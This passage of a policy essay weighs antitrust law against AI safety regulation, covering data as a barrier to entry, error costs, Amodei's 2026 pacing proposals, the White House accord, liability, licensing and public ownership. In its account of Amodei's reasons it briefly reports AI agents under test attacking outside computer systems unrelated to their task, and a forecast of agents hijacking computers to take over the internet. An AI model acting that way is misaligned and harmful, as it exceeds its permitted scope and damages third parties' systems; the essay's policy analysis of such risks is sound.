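ICLE had made a broader case against the idea that data is a barrier to entry in comments to the US Justice Department. Its main empirical point is that data has diminishing returns, so a firm needs enough data but gains little from having the most. The most useful data may also be specific to the task. Uber had no customer data when it challenged taxi companies that did. And the companies with the most data did not produce the first successful chatbot, although Meta had perhaps the world's biggest collection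 of real conversations. ICLE's market figures date from 2023 and early 2024, when ChatGPT was far ahead of Google's chatbot. Google has since become one of the leaders again. That weakens the inference that its data and other resources were of little use, but it bears out ICLE's prediction that the big platforms would be important competitors to OpenAI.

*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a Mercatus Center paper, argues that newcomers can license data, collect it from the web or generate it artificially. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that outperformed GPT-4. The paper also opposes requiring companies to share their data with rivals, because they would have less reason to collect it and the recipients might not keep it safe.

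Part of this dispute is over the definition of a barrier to entry. The Mercatus paper counts an entry cost as a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than intervention would, so data could keep newcomers out and still not be a barrier. The factual disagreement is over what happens as free data runs out. The paper acknowledges that developers have already used much of the public web and that training too heavily on artificial data makes models worse. It expects owners of private data to sell to large and small developers alike. If a dominant developer bought exclusive rights instead, the paper would rely on the Sherman Act's existing limits on exclusive dealing.

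### Some market power may be useful

The third feature is that a little market power may help innovation. Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize. Aghion and Howitt's work supports an inverted-U relationship, in which innovation is highest at a moderate level of competition. Patents work on the same principle by rewarding inventors with a temporary monopoly. About four companies lead in AI, and each new model lets its owner charge more until followers catch up, which gives the owner a reason to build the next one. Goldstein and Salib suggest that today's concentration might be close to ideal, but this is a conjecture because they do not estimate where AI sits on the curve.

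If AI did become a natural monopoly, their first choice would be to do nothing for the time being. They firmly reject utility regulation, in which the state accepts a single supplier and sets its prices and quality. Experts disagree about how to improve AI, they say, and the only way to find out who is right is to let many companies make large bets. They object less to measures that add competitors, but doubt that a subsidised or state-run developer could achieve much in an industry where Meta has reportedly offered engineers $100 million. They would support a public laboratory with a specific goal that the market is unlikely to pursue. They think distributing AI companies' profits to users would be a mistake, at least for now, because the companies are spending the money on research. In the long run they want the gains shared widely, but see taxation and ordinary regulation as the more obvious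 ways to do this.

Goldstein and Salib's argument covers only models. They agree that chips and cloud computing look considerably more concentrated, and they set aside what happens when one company owns several layers. Their argument therefore does little to reassure a developer like Larch, whose problem was that its cloud supplier was also its competitor.

### The cost of judicial mistakes

The preference for waiting also draws on an older theory about court errors. A court can condemn conduct that was good for customers (a false positive) or permit conduct that was bad for them (a false negative). Easterbrook argued in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) that false positives do more lasting damage. Once a court condemns a practice, every other firm that uses it risks penalties, however beneficial the practice is. If a court wrongly spares a monopolist, high prices will eventually attract competitors.

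How sure a court should be before it condemns a practice depends heavily on how long its mistakes would last. Suppose that wrongly condemning a harmless practice and wrongly tolerating a monopoly would each cost the public $1 billion a year. If the bad precedent survives for 20 years but rivals wear down the monopoly in three, the mistakes cost $20 billion and $3 billion. To minimise the expected loss, the court should then condemn a practice only if it is at least 87% sure that the practice is harmful. If the monopoly would also last 20 years, the threshold falls to 50%.

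In *Error Costs in Digital Markets*, Manne (2020) argues that the danger of false positives is greatest in innovative industries. Courts are more likely to misread a business practice they have not seen before, and a wrong ruling discourages later innovators as well as the defendant. He also prefers broad standards, applied case by case, to detailed rules made in advance, because judges can adjust a standard as they learn. He concedes that standards deter bad conduct less effectively and cost more to administer.

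Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, accepts the method but rejects the assumptions that conservatives use in it. Companies such as Kodak, IBM and US Steel did lose their dominance, but generally after decades. Baker cites a study of 81 international cartels that lasted more than eight years on average, 80% of which were ended by enforcement. Replacing three years with eight in the example above lowers the threshold from 87% to 71%. False negatives can also reduce innovation. Microsoft protected its Windows monopoly by shutting out new web browsers and the Java programming language, which might have made Windows less important.

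Hovenkamp (2022), in *Antitrust Error Costs*, goes further, arguing that when Easterbrook wrote, economists were already abandoning the models behind his optimism, and that later evidence increasingly shows American merger policy went wrong in the mid-1980s. This criticism is harder to dismiss because Hovenkamp also opposes the New Brandeis school. Manne answered earlier criticism of this kind by arguing that the newer economics shows how a practice could do harm but gives judges no realistic way to tell when it does.

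Easterbrook admitted that the long run, in which markets correct themselves, "may be a long time coming" and thought the purpose of antitrust was to hasten it. His argument is therefore stronger for some layers of the AI industry than for others. If followers can match a leading model within a year or two, a wrongly tolerated monopoly in models will not last long. It is much less safe to assume that competitors will catch up quickly where they need a chip factory.

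### Ferguson's worry about suppliers

Ferguson similarly distinguishes competition among AI developers from risks in the markets that supply them. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports his remarks at a forum in Aspen that August. He called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and pointed to new models appearing almost weekly. He would not say whether four or five big laboratories were enough, but he took the falling cost of building a competitive model as a good sign. He was concerned about chips, energy and construction, where an existing monopolist could squeeze AI developers or a company could buy control of a chokepoint.

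Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, warned the FTC not to "charge headlong to regulate AI", but wanted it to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers to limit competition from them. ICLE is less concerned about such partnerships. It argues that they give start-ups the money and computing power they need to challenge the leading companies, and that a minority stake does not give the investor control. ICLE wrote this before the FTC published its findings about revenue sharing and exclusive rights in some of these deals.

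Existing law is better suited to Ferguson's worry about acquisitions that create chokepoints than to his worry about a squeeze on developers. The Clayton Act lets the FTC challenge such acquisitions. But a supplier that already has a monopoly may be free to charge developers ruinous prices, since the Supreme Court rejected much the same complaint in the AT&T broadband case. Someone who shares his worry about a squeeze therefore has some reason to want more protection than the law now provides, at least for chips and energy.

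### Safety harms and the race

Supporters of existing antitrust law disagree about safety regulation. Goldstein and Salib want governments to regulate AI that could help terrorists make biological weapons or that pursues goals its makers cannot control, but they think antimonopoly rules are the wrong tool. The Mercatus paper favours "permissionless innovation", which lets companies experiment unless somebody can identify a clear harm. Ferguson took a similar position before a House committee in 2025, saying that the FTC would "address problems as they arise", according to The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*.

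The error-cost argument does not justify waiting in matters of safety. Easterbrook could tolerate false negatives because the harm from a monopoly shrinks as competitors arrive. Competition cannot undo permanent harm, such as deaths from an engineered virus, so wrongly permitting something may well be the worse mistake in those cases. Goldstein and Salib can therefore consistently favor restraint in antitrust and early action on safety.

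They also call the danger to humanity "orthogonal" to market power, which is harder to accept. They defend today's market structure on the grounds that it produces rapid innovation. If each advance also carries a risk that developers do not bear, the structure that produces the fastest progress may not be the best for the public. Followers that can catch up cheaply make the problem worse. A developer that is six months ahead can spend at most six extra months on testing before it loses its lead, and if the leaders agreed to slow down together, the followers would soon catch up.

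Enforcing existing antitrust law more vigorously would not stop such a race, because the companies in it are already competing. Some antitrust experts quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* believe current doctrine would let rivals coordinate to prevent a catastrophe, citing official guidance that allows companies to share information about cybersecurity. But sharing such information is a much smaller step than agreeing to build more slowly. Goldstein and Salib instead propose a state-run laboratory in a separate paper, *How to Stop an AI Arms Race*.

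## The case for letting rival AI developers slow down together

Others think competition itself is the market failure, and they want governments to allow or require AI companies to slow down together. Researchers at OpenAI set out the reasoning in 2019. It became a political dispute in September 2026, when Amodei, the head of one of the leading developers, took it up.

### Responsible development as a collective action problem

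A company usually has three reasons to make its products safe. Customers avoid dangerous products, courts make the company pay for injuries, and regulators set standards. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue that these incentives are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge a complex model's safety, some of the harm falls on outsiders, and in 2019 it was unclear who would be liable to them for harm caused by an autonomous system.

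Care also takes time, so a careful company may lose the advantages of being first. The first company to market may win customers who then find it hard to switch, and it can hire scarce staff and buy scarce chips before anyone else. Askell and colleagues admit that this advantage may be weak in AI. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. If so, speed is worth less and a race to the bottom is less likely. But the race may never end, so that companies keep hurrying just to stay ahead. In that case, a leader with a small lead has the most reason to trade safety for speed.

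Drug makers also have a lot to gain from being first, since a patent can keep competitors out for years. They generally do not compete by cutting back on safety, because the usual incentives to be careful are strong in their industry. A regulator will not let them sell a drug until trials have shown that it is safe and effective, and patients can sue over injuries. On this reasoning, competition leads to carelessness only where those incentives are weak, and a government can prevent it by strengthening them.

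Until a government does so, the companies have a collective action problem, or coordination failure. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation easier, four of which match figures in the earlier example of developers A and B. Cooperation is more likely if both firms do well when both test their models ($8 billion each), if both do badly when both cut testing ($2 billion each), if a firm that tests alone loses little (it lost $1 billion), and if a firm that cuts testing alone gains little (it earned $11 billion).

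The fifth factor is trust, which makes no difference in the original example because A earns more by cutting testing whatever B does. But suppose that staff and investors would punish a firm that was the only one to cut testing, costing it $4 billion. That firm would then earn $7 billion instead of $11 billion, and A would do best by copying B. If B tests, A earns $8 billion by testing and $7 billion by cutting. If B cuts, A loses $1 billion by testing and earns $2 billion by cutting. A can therefore expect to earn more by testing if it is more than 75% sure that B will test, which makes any reliable way of checking on B valuable.

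Askell and colleagues suggest four strategies: correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening companies to more outside oversight, and rewarding high standards. None of these requires rivals to agree on how fast to develop AI.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September 2026, arguing that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. He had dismissed the idea in 2023, when models were too weak for longer study to reveal much about their dangers. He changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task.

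Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he got from the incident to the forecast. The case for slowing down does not depend on that forecast, though. Amodei mainly claims that spending an extra year or two on testing models and making them follow their developers' intentions would greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

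His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, as some bank supervisors have, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

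The antitrust request belongs to the second step. Amodei wrote in his outline of the plan only that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". The support he wanted was the antitrust waiver that Miller describes. But in a later passage, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate. Since laws take time to pass, he wanted companies to start setting standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

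The Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, had already said it expected the company to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A contributor to Lawfare took this as the clearest example of how uncertainty about antitrust law discourages developers from cooperating on safety, a problem he had described in March. The statement also shows why Amodei put evaluators first, since a promise to pause if others do is worth little unless each company can check whether the others have paused.

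Checking compliance would be much harder across borders. Amodei offered the Cold War's SALT treaties as a model for limiting recursive self-improvement, but The New Indian Express points out that those treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre that is training its own successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, but China would have to let them in.

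### Rivals agree and Washington refuses

Amodei's main competitors supported him within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit outside evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". According to Miller, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a version of the idea. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman also differed on the law, saying OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Within about a week, four consumers had used both men's words in a class action that accuses the companies of agreeing to slow down.

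Within three days of the essay, President Trump had rejected a slowdown, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. This is the simplest form of the argument for racing, which holds that if the winner takes everything, a country gains nothing by finishing second with a safer model.

Some senators had been working on an exemption well before the essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that earlier in 2026 they secured a narrow one for AI companies in the defence policy bill, which Congress has to pass every year. Amodei's request drew more attention to the idea and more opposition. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was suspicious of calls for an exemption. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports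 that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies asked whether an exemption would strengthen the largest developers. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", since investors use "moat" to mean whatever protects a business from competitors.

The two sides may have been discussing different requests. PYMNTS describes a narrow waiver that would let developers set safety standards together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says that companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could coordinate a slowdown. With a waiver for standards, each company would remain free to build as fast as the standards allowed, but an exemption for a slowdown would let rivals decide together when customers get better products.

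Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. They accepted some talks between rivals, though, and suggested how to structure them until the federal government took the lead. By mid-November the question had reached the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. In its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors debated whether existing law already allowed enough cooperation on safety or whether companies needed clearer guidance from the agencies.

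### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, about two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

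The accord is one page long. As IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out, each company that trains and deploys frontier models undertakes to:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not break into other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to see that problems are fixed;
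- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they accepted that turning the commitments into law might make sense later. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Basu (2026) argues in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as complete.

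The accord has rival companies meet regularly to set standards, but none of its reported terms protects them from antitrust law or limits how fast they develop AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an economic model to argue that the accord would not slow the race, because each company gains as much from hurrying as before.

The accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If two companies each chose their own auditor and tests, each would learn very little from a good report on the other. The accord might still have built trust if its audits had let each company see what the others were doing.

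### From a waiver to a law

By late November Amodei was asking mainly for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he proposed five principles for an AI safety law. Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. They would also have to accept outside testing and audits, admit embedded evaluators, and wait before using a much more capable model to build its successor. The authorities could stop training or release if a company's safeguards fell short of the standard for a model that powerful.

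Of the measures listed, the waiting period comes closest to directly limiting the pace of AI development. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. The wait would have the greatest effect when development was fastest. If each model is needed to build the next, a 90-day wait would lengthen a one-year development cycle by about a quarter. If AI had cut that cycle to one month, the same wait would make it four times as long.

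A legal waiting period also avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not agreed with each other to do anything. It would bind even companies that refused to join a voluntary pact. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." But Congress would have to pass that law, and the case for a waiver rested on the fear that Congress would act too late.

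Anthropic meanwhile took some steps alone. To improve security and alignment, it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It also began testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research to improve the next generation, which would lengthen a one-month cycle by about half.

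Other leaders made their own appeals on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Hassabis backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. But there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay, according to Ya Libnan.

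Some critics thought the new plan was too weak. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control and said he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to do it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes careful developers can build it safely.

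### A cartel with a good excuse?

Developers that agree to slow down are agreeing to offer customers less than competition would. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output or innovation. The agreement could also be very profitable. Suppose two developers equally split a market worth $20 billion a year, and each spends $3 billion a year on better models mainly to avoid losing customers to the other. If both stop, their shares stay the same and each saves $3 billion a year, while customers pay the same price for older models. The companies would want this deal even if AI were perfectly safe, so their eagerness to slow down together does not show that the public needs them to.

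Rules that apply to everyone can serve the same purpose. Il Foglio describes Amodei's plan as a cartel of the largest companies, all of them American, that would raise their rivals' costs. Anthropic takes on a burden when it lets evaluators in. If the government then makes every competitor do the same, the burden no longer puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, and it may hurt smaller companies more. Il Foglio argues that Amodei plays both roles in what the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists", an alliance between people who want a law on moral grounds and people who profit from it.

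Sacks made the charge more specific in response to the second essay. He said that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the law to apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, although frontier models use about 10²⁷, or 100 times as many. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his example of a start-up that adapts a downloadable model above the 10²⁵ threshold and then has to comply with the whole law. Compliance costs are largely fixed, so they take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.5% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and half the revenue of one earning $100 million.

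Anthropic also had commercial reasons to want a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that in September the company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. A pause then might have preserved its lead. Google was catching up by the time of the second essay, which OhmyNews considers another reason for suspicion. The American Conservative adds that METR, the evaluation group Amodei named as an example, gets some of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

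These facts are good reasons not to let Anthropic write the rules, but weaker reasons to let the race continue. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to the industry policing itself. Amodei has conceded much of that point, writing in a passage from the second essay, which thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and courts to hold developers liable for careless harm even if they have obeyed the regulations, whereas a company that only wanted protection would probably have asked for the opposite.

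Anthropic's unilateral steps are also some evidence of sincerity, since a six-week delay gives competitors time to catch up. The evidence is limited because the company continued smaller-scale research during the delay. thezvi, who supports the idea of embedded evaluators, reports that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

Sacks's complaint about the threshold is easier to settle than the argument over motives. Congress could set it at 10²⁷, which would cover today's frontier models and spare most small companies. The law would then miss smaller models that people can download and strip of safeguards, which safety advocates have long worried about. But if Sacks has described the lobbying correctly, Amodei would have to explain why he needed a threshold 100 times lower, because his stated principles cover only companies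 at or near the frontier.

The terms of a pacing agreement could also partly answer the objection that it is a cartel. In the example of the two developers, each company profits because it keeps the $3 billion it saves. If the agreement required each to spend that money on safety research, and outside evaluators checked that it did, neither would profit from the saving. Customers would still wait longer for better models, but the public would get $6 billion a year of safety research in return. An agreement that let the companies keep the money would be much harder to tell from an ordinary cartel.

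## The case for safety law, licensing and public ownership

A legislature could make AI developers more careful without needing them to agree with one another. Supporters of this approach think competition law is the wrong tool because the worst harm from AI would fall on third parties rather than come from high prices. Their proposals range from making developers pay for catastrophes to putting the most advanced work under government control.

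### A separate tool for each aim

Changing the number of sellers does not put an external cost into the price. Suppose each unit in the earlier example of monopoly pricing also does an expected $4 of harm to outsiders, and a safeguard costing $1 a unit would cut that expected harm to $1. Neither a monopolist nor competing firms would buy the safeguard, because they would pay for it and outsiders would benefit. They would buy it if they had to compensate outsiders for the harm.

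| | Units sold | Harm to outsiders | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monopoly, no compensation** | 4 | $16 | $8 |
| **Competition, no compensation** | 8 | $32 | $0 |
| **Monopoly, full compensation** | 3 | $3 | $13.50 |
| **Competition, full compensation** | 6 | $6 | $18 |

Net benefit is the buyers' gain plus the firms' profit, minus any uncompensated harm. If firms pay no compensation, breaking up the monopoly doubles the harm and reduces the net benefit to zero. If they do pay, the breakup raises the net benefit by $4.50. Neither policy can replace the other, because with competition alone firms don't buy the safeguard, and with compensation alone the monopolist still charges $7 for something that costs $4 in all. Jan Tinbergen argued that a government with several independent aims generally needs at least as many policy instruments, which economists call the Tinbergen rule.

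In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) similarly finds that in the simplest models of accidents that hurt outsiders, competition does not make firms less careful, provided that liability works properly. This result is weaker when safety research has a large upfront cost and rivals can copy the results, because each competing firm then has less reason to fund the research.

A government could also tax the harm, but it would need to know how large the harm was. As *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, a tax that underestimates the harm leaves part of it unpriced. If the government set the tax at a quarter of the true figure, the safeguard in the example would cost a firm $1 a unit and save it only 75 cents in tax, so no firm would buy it.

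### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability lets the state wait until harm has happened, so officials don't need to know how to make a model safe. A court still has to decide whether the model caused the harm and how much to award in damages. Under ordinary negligence law, victims must also prove that the developer was careless. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), template legislation for US states, would remove that requirement by making developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were not at fault. It would apply when a frontier model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or major disruption to critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted autonomously, or use a contract to shift the cost to its customers.

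OpenAI has supported nearly the opposite rule, an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). The protection would begin at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability would begin at close to the same threshold.

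Even under strict liability, a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $5 billion, so it has a financial reason to spend at most $5 billion on preventing the accident. Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap. An insurer with more of its own money at stake has a reason to inspect the developer, charge more for risky conduct and refuse cover if the risk is too high. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites oil shipping as a precedent, where nearly all major ports turn away tankers that lack liability cover.

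Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a fuller model, based on the nuclear industry. Developers alone would be strictly liable for AI catastrophes, up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves, and would have to insure against them. The cap keeps the risk insurable, but developers would not be liable for any harm above it. The Future of Life Institute's bill has neither a cap nor an insurance requirement.

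In the 2025 article, Trout argues for a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the leading developers. It would be a deliberate monopoly and would cover only catastrophic risks. No developer could meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Because the insurer would cover every leading developer, it would have no stake in which of them won the race, and it could pay for safety research that would benefit them all. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the article.

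Liability and insurance work through the threat of having to pay for an accident. That threat is weaker when an accident is too large for any insurer to cover, and it disappears if nobody is left to sue. Critch and Amodei worry most about these cases, which are the reason to check models beforehand.

### Mandatory tests and the power to block

In June 2026, three months before he called for a slowdown, Amodei proposed mandatory testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Until then he had mostly asked for laws that made developers publish their safety procedures, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much a model could do to attack computer systems. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Independent testers would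 examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable.

The state would have to decide which results were too dangerous and whose tests to trust. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which accompanied the essay, tries to limit how much officials must rely on their own judgment. Each developer would assess its own models and give at least one independent evaluator the unredacted results and access to its most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Under one option, the agency could act only on specific grounds, such as a missing report or an evaluator's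 finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own opinion of a model. Another would require it to go to court before acting.

Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of a plan OpenAI published eight days earlier, finding that most of what would make it work "has yet to be built". The central difference between the two plans is that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release.

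### Licensing

Testing rules let a company operate until an official objects, whereas a full licensing system would require it to get permission before starting. Altman proposed such a system to the US Senate in 2023, with an agency that would license AI projects above a certain scale and could revoke those licences. The state would then need to judge a developer's competence in advance, as well as its finished models.

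The leading bill in Congress makes little use of licensing. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives in July, and LegiScan lists it as pending in committee. The bill would require a large developer to file a statement and pay a fee before building or running a frontier model. But the statement covers only details such as the company's name, address and owners, so the requirement is closer to registering a business than to getting a drug approved.

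The bill would instead require testers to be licensed. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days provisionally or 90 days under a final order. The Secretary would need a new finding to renew a final order, and would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer demanded one.

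The penalties may be too small to deter ordinary violations. The maximum is $1 million a day for most breaches ($365 million over a year) and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order ($3.65 billion over a year). In the example of developers A and B, only a fine above $3 billion made testing worthwhile. A year of the larger penalty would exceed that amount, but a year of the penalty for breaching day-to-day safety duties would fall far below it unless a company committed many violations at once.

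CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills have so far failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice have become law.

### A single project and public ownership

The state would have the most control under a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a US congressional commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024. But the commission wanted to win a race, and the paper warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving AI to private companies would.

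Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a version meant to end the race. The United States would found it with eight allies, including the Netherlands and Japan, which supply essential chip-making technology. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and hire existing companies to do the project's training. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but releasing a model would need a two-thirds majority and the consent of two thirds of the founders. Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get shares in it and cheap access to its AI, while those that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

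The economic logic is the same as in the merger between A and B, where a single owner tests both firms' products because it bears both firms' losses. Forethought hopes that a monopoly would give the project time to pause at dangerous moments. But to get far enough ahead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, which would speed up AI at first. The governments would also need far more knowledge than a regulator, who can reject an unsafe model without knowing how to build a better one, because the project's managers would have to build that better model themselves.

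*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines a similar allied project with domestic regulation and institutions modelled on nuclear inspection and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* instead favours keeping development in private companies with shareholders around the world, within a government framework of rules. It presents this as more practical than a single project, especially if AGI is close.

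Governments could also buy or take shares in AI companies. Senator Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on the largest ones, payable in stock, that would give the public votes and equal representation on their boards, according to Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*. OpenAI has suggested a 5% government stake. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) favours limited stakes that might carry no votes. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for complete public ownership.

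These stakes would affect the race very differently. A government with half the votes at both A and B could insist that both test, and would have a financial reason to do so, since their combined profit is highest when both test. A 5% stake without votes would give it a share of the profit but no control over testing. With either stake, the government would consider harm to outsiders only if its representatives chose to. Steve Forbes, the head of Forbes Media, objects that government ownership would blur the line between regulator and participant. Whether that much state power would itself be dangerous is a separate question.

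### Why obeying a law is not a conspiracy

A law that made every developer stop training at a certain level of capability would, like Amodei's waiting period, involve no agreement between developers. The US Supreme Court distinguished laws from agreements in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), after landlords argued that the Californian city's rent ceilings were price fixing. The Court accepted that the landlords would have broken the law by agreeing on the same ceilings, even to help their tenants. But the city had imposed the ceilings, and the Court held that competitors do not conspire merely by obeying the same law.

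But the government has to make the decision itself. The Court contrasted Berkeley's ordinance with "hybrid" schemes, in which the state enforces terms that private companies have chosen. In one of these, California made wine merchants charge prices that producers had set, without reviewing whether the prices were reasonable. By analogy, a state law that told developers to stop at a threshold chosen by a public agency should be safe, but one that enforced whatever threshold the leading developers picked might not be. An act of Congress would be safer in either case, because Congress can override the Sherman Act.

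### Incumbents, ignorance and other countries

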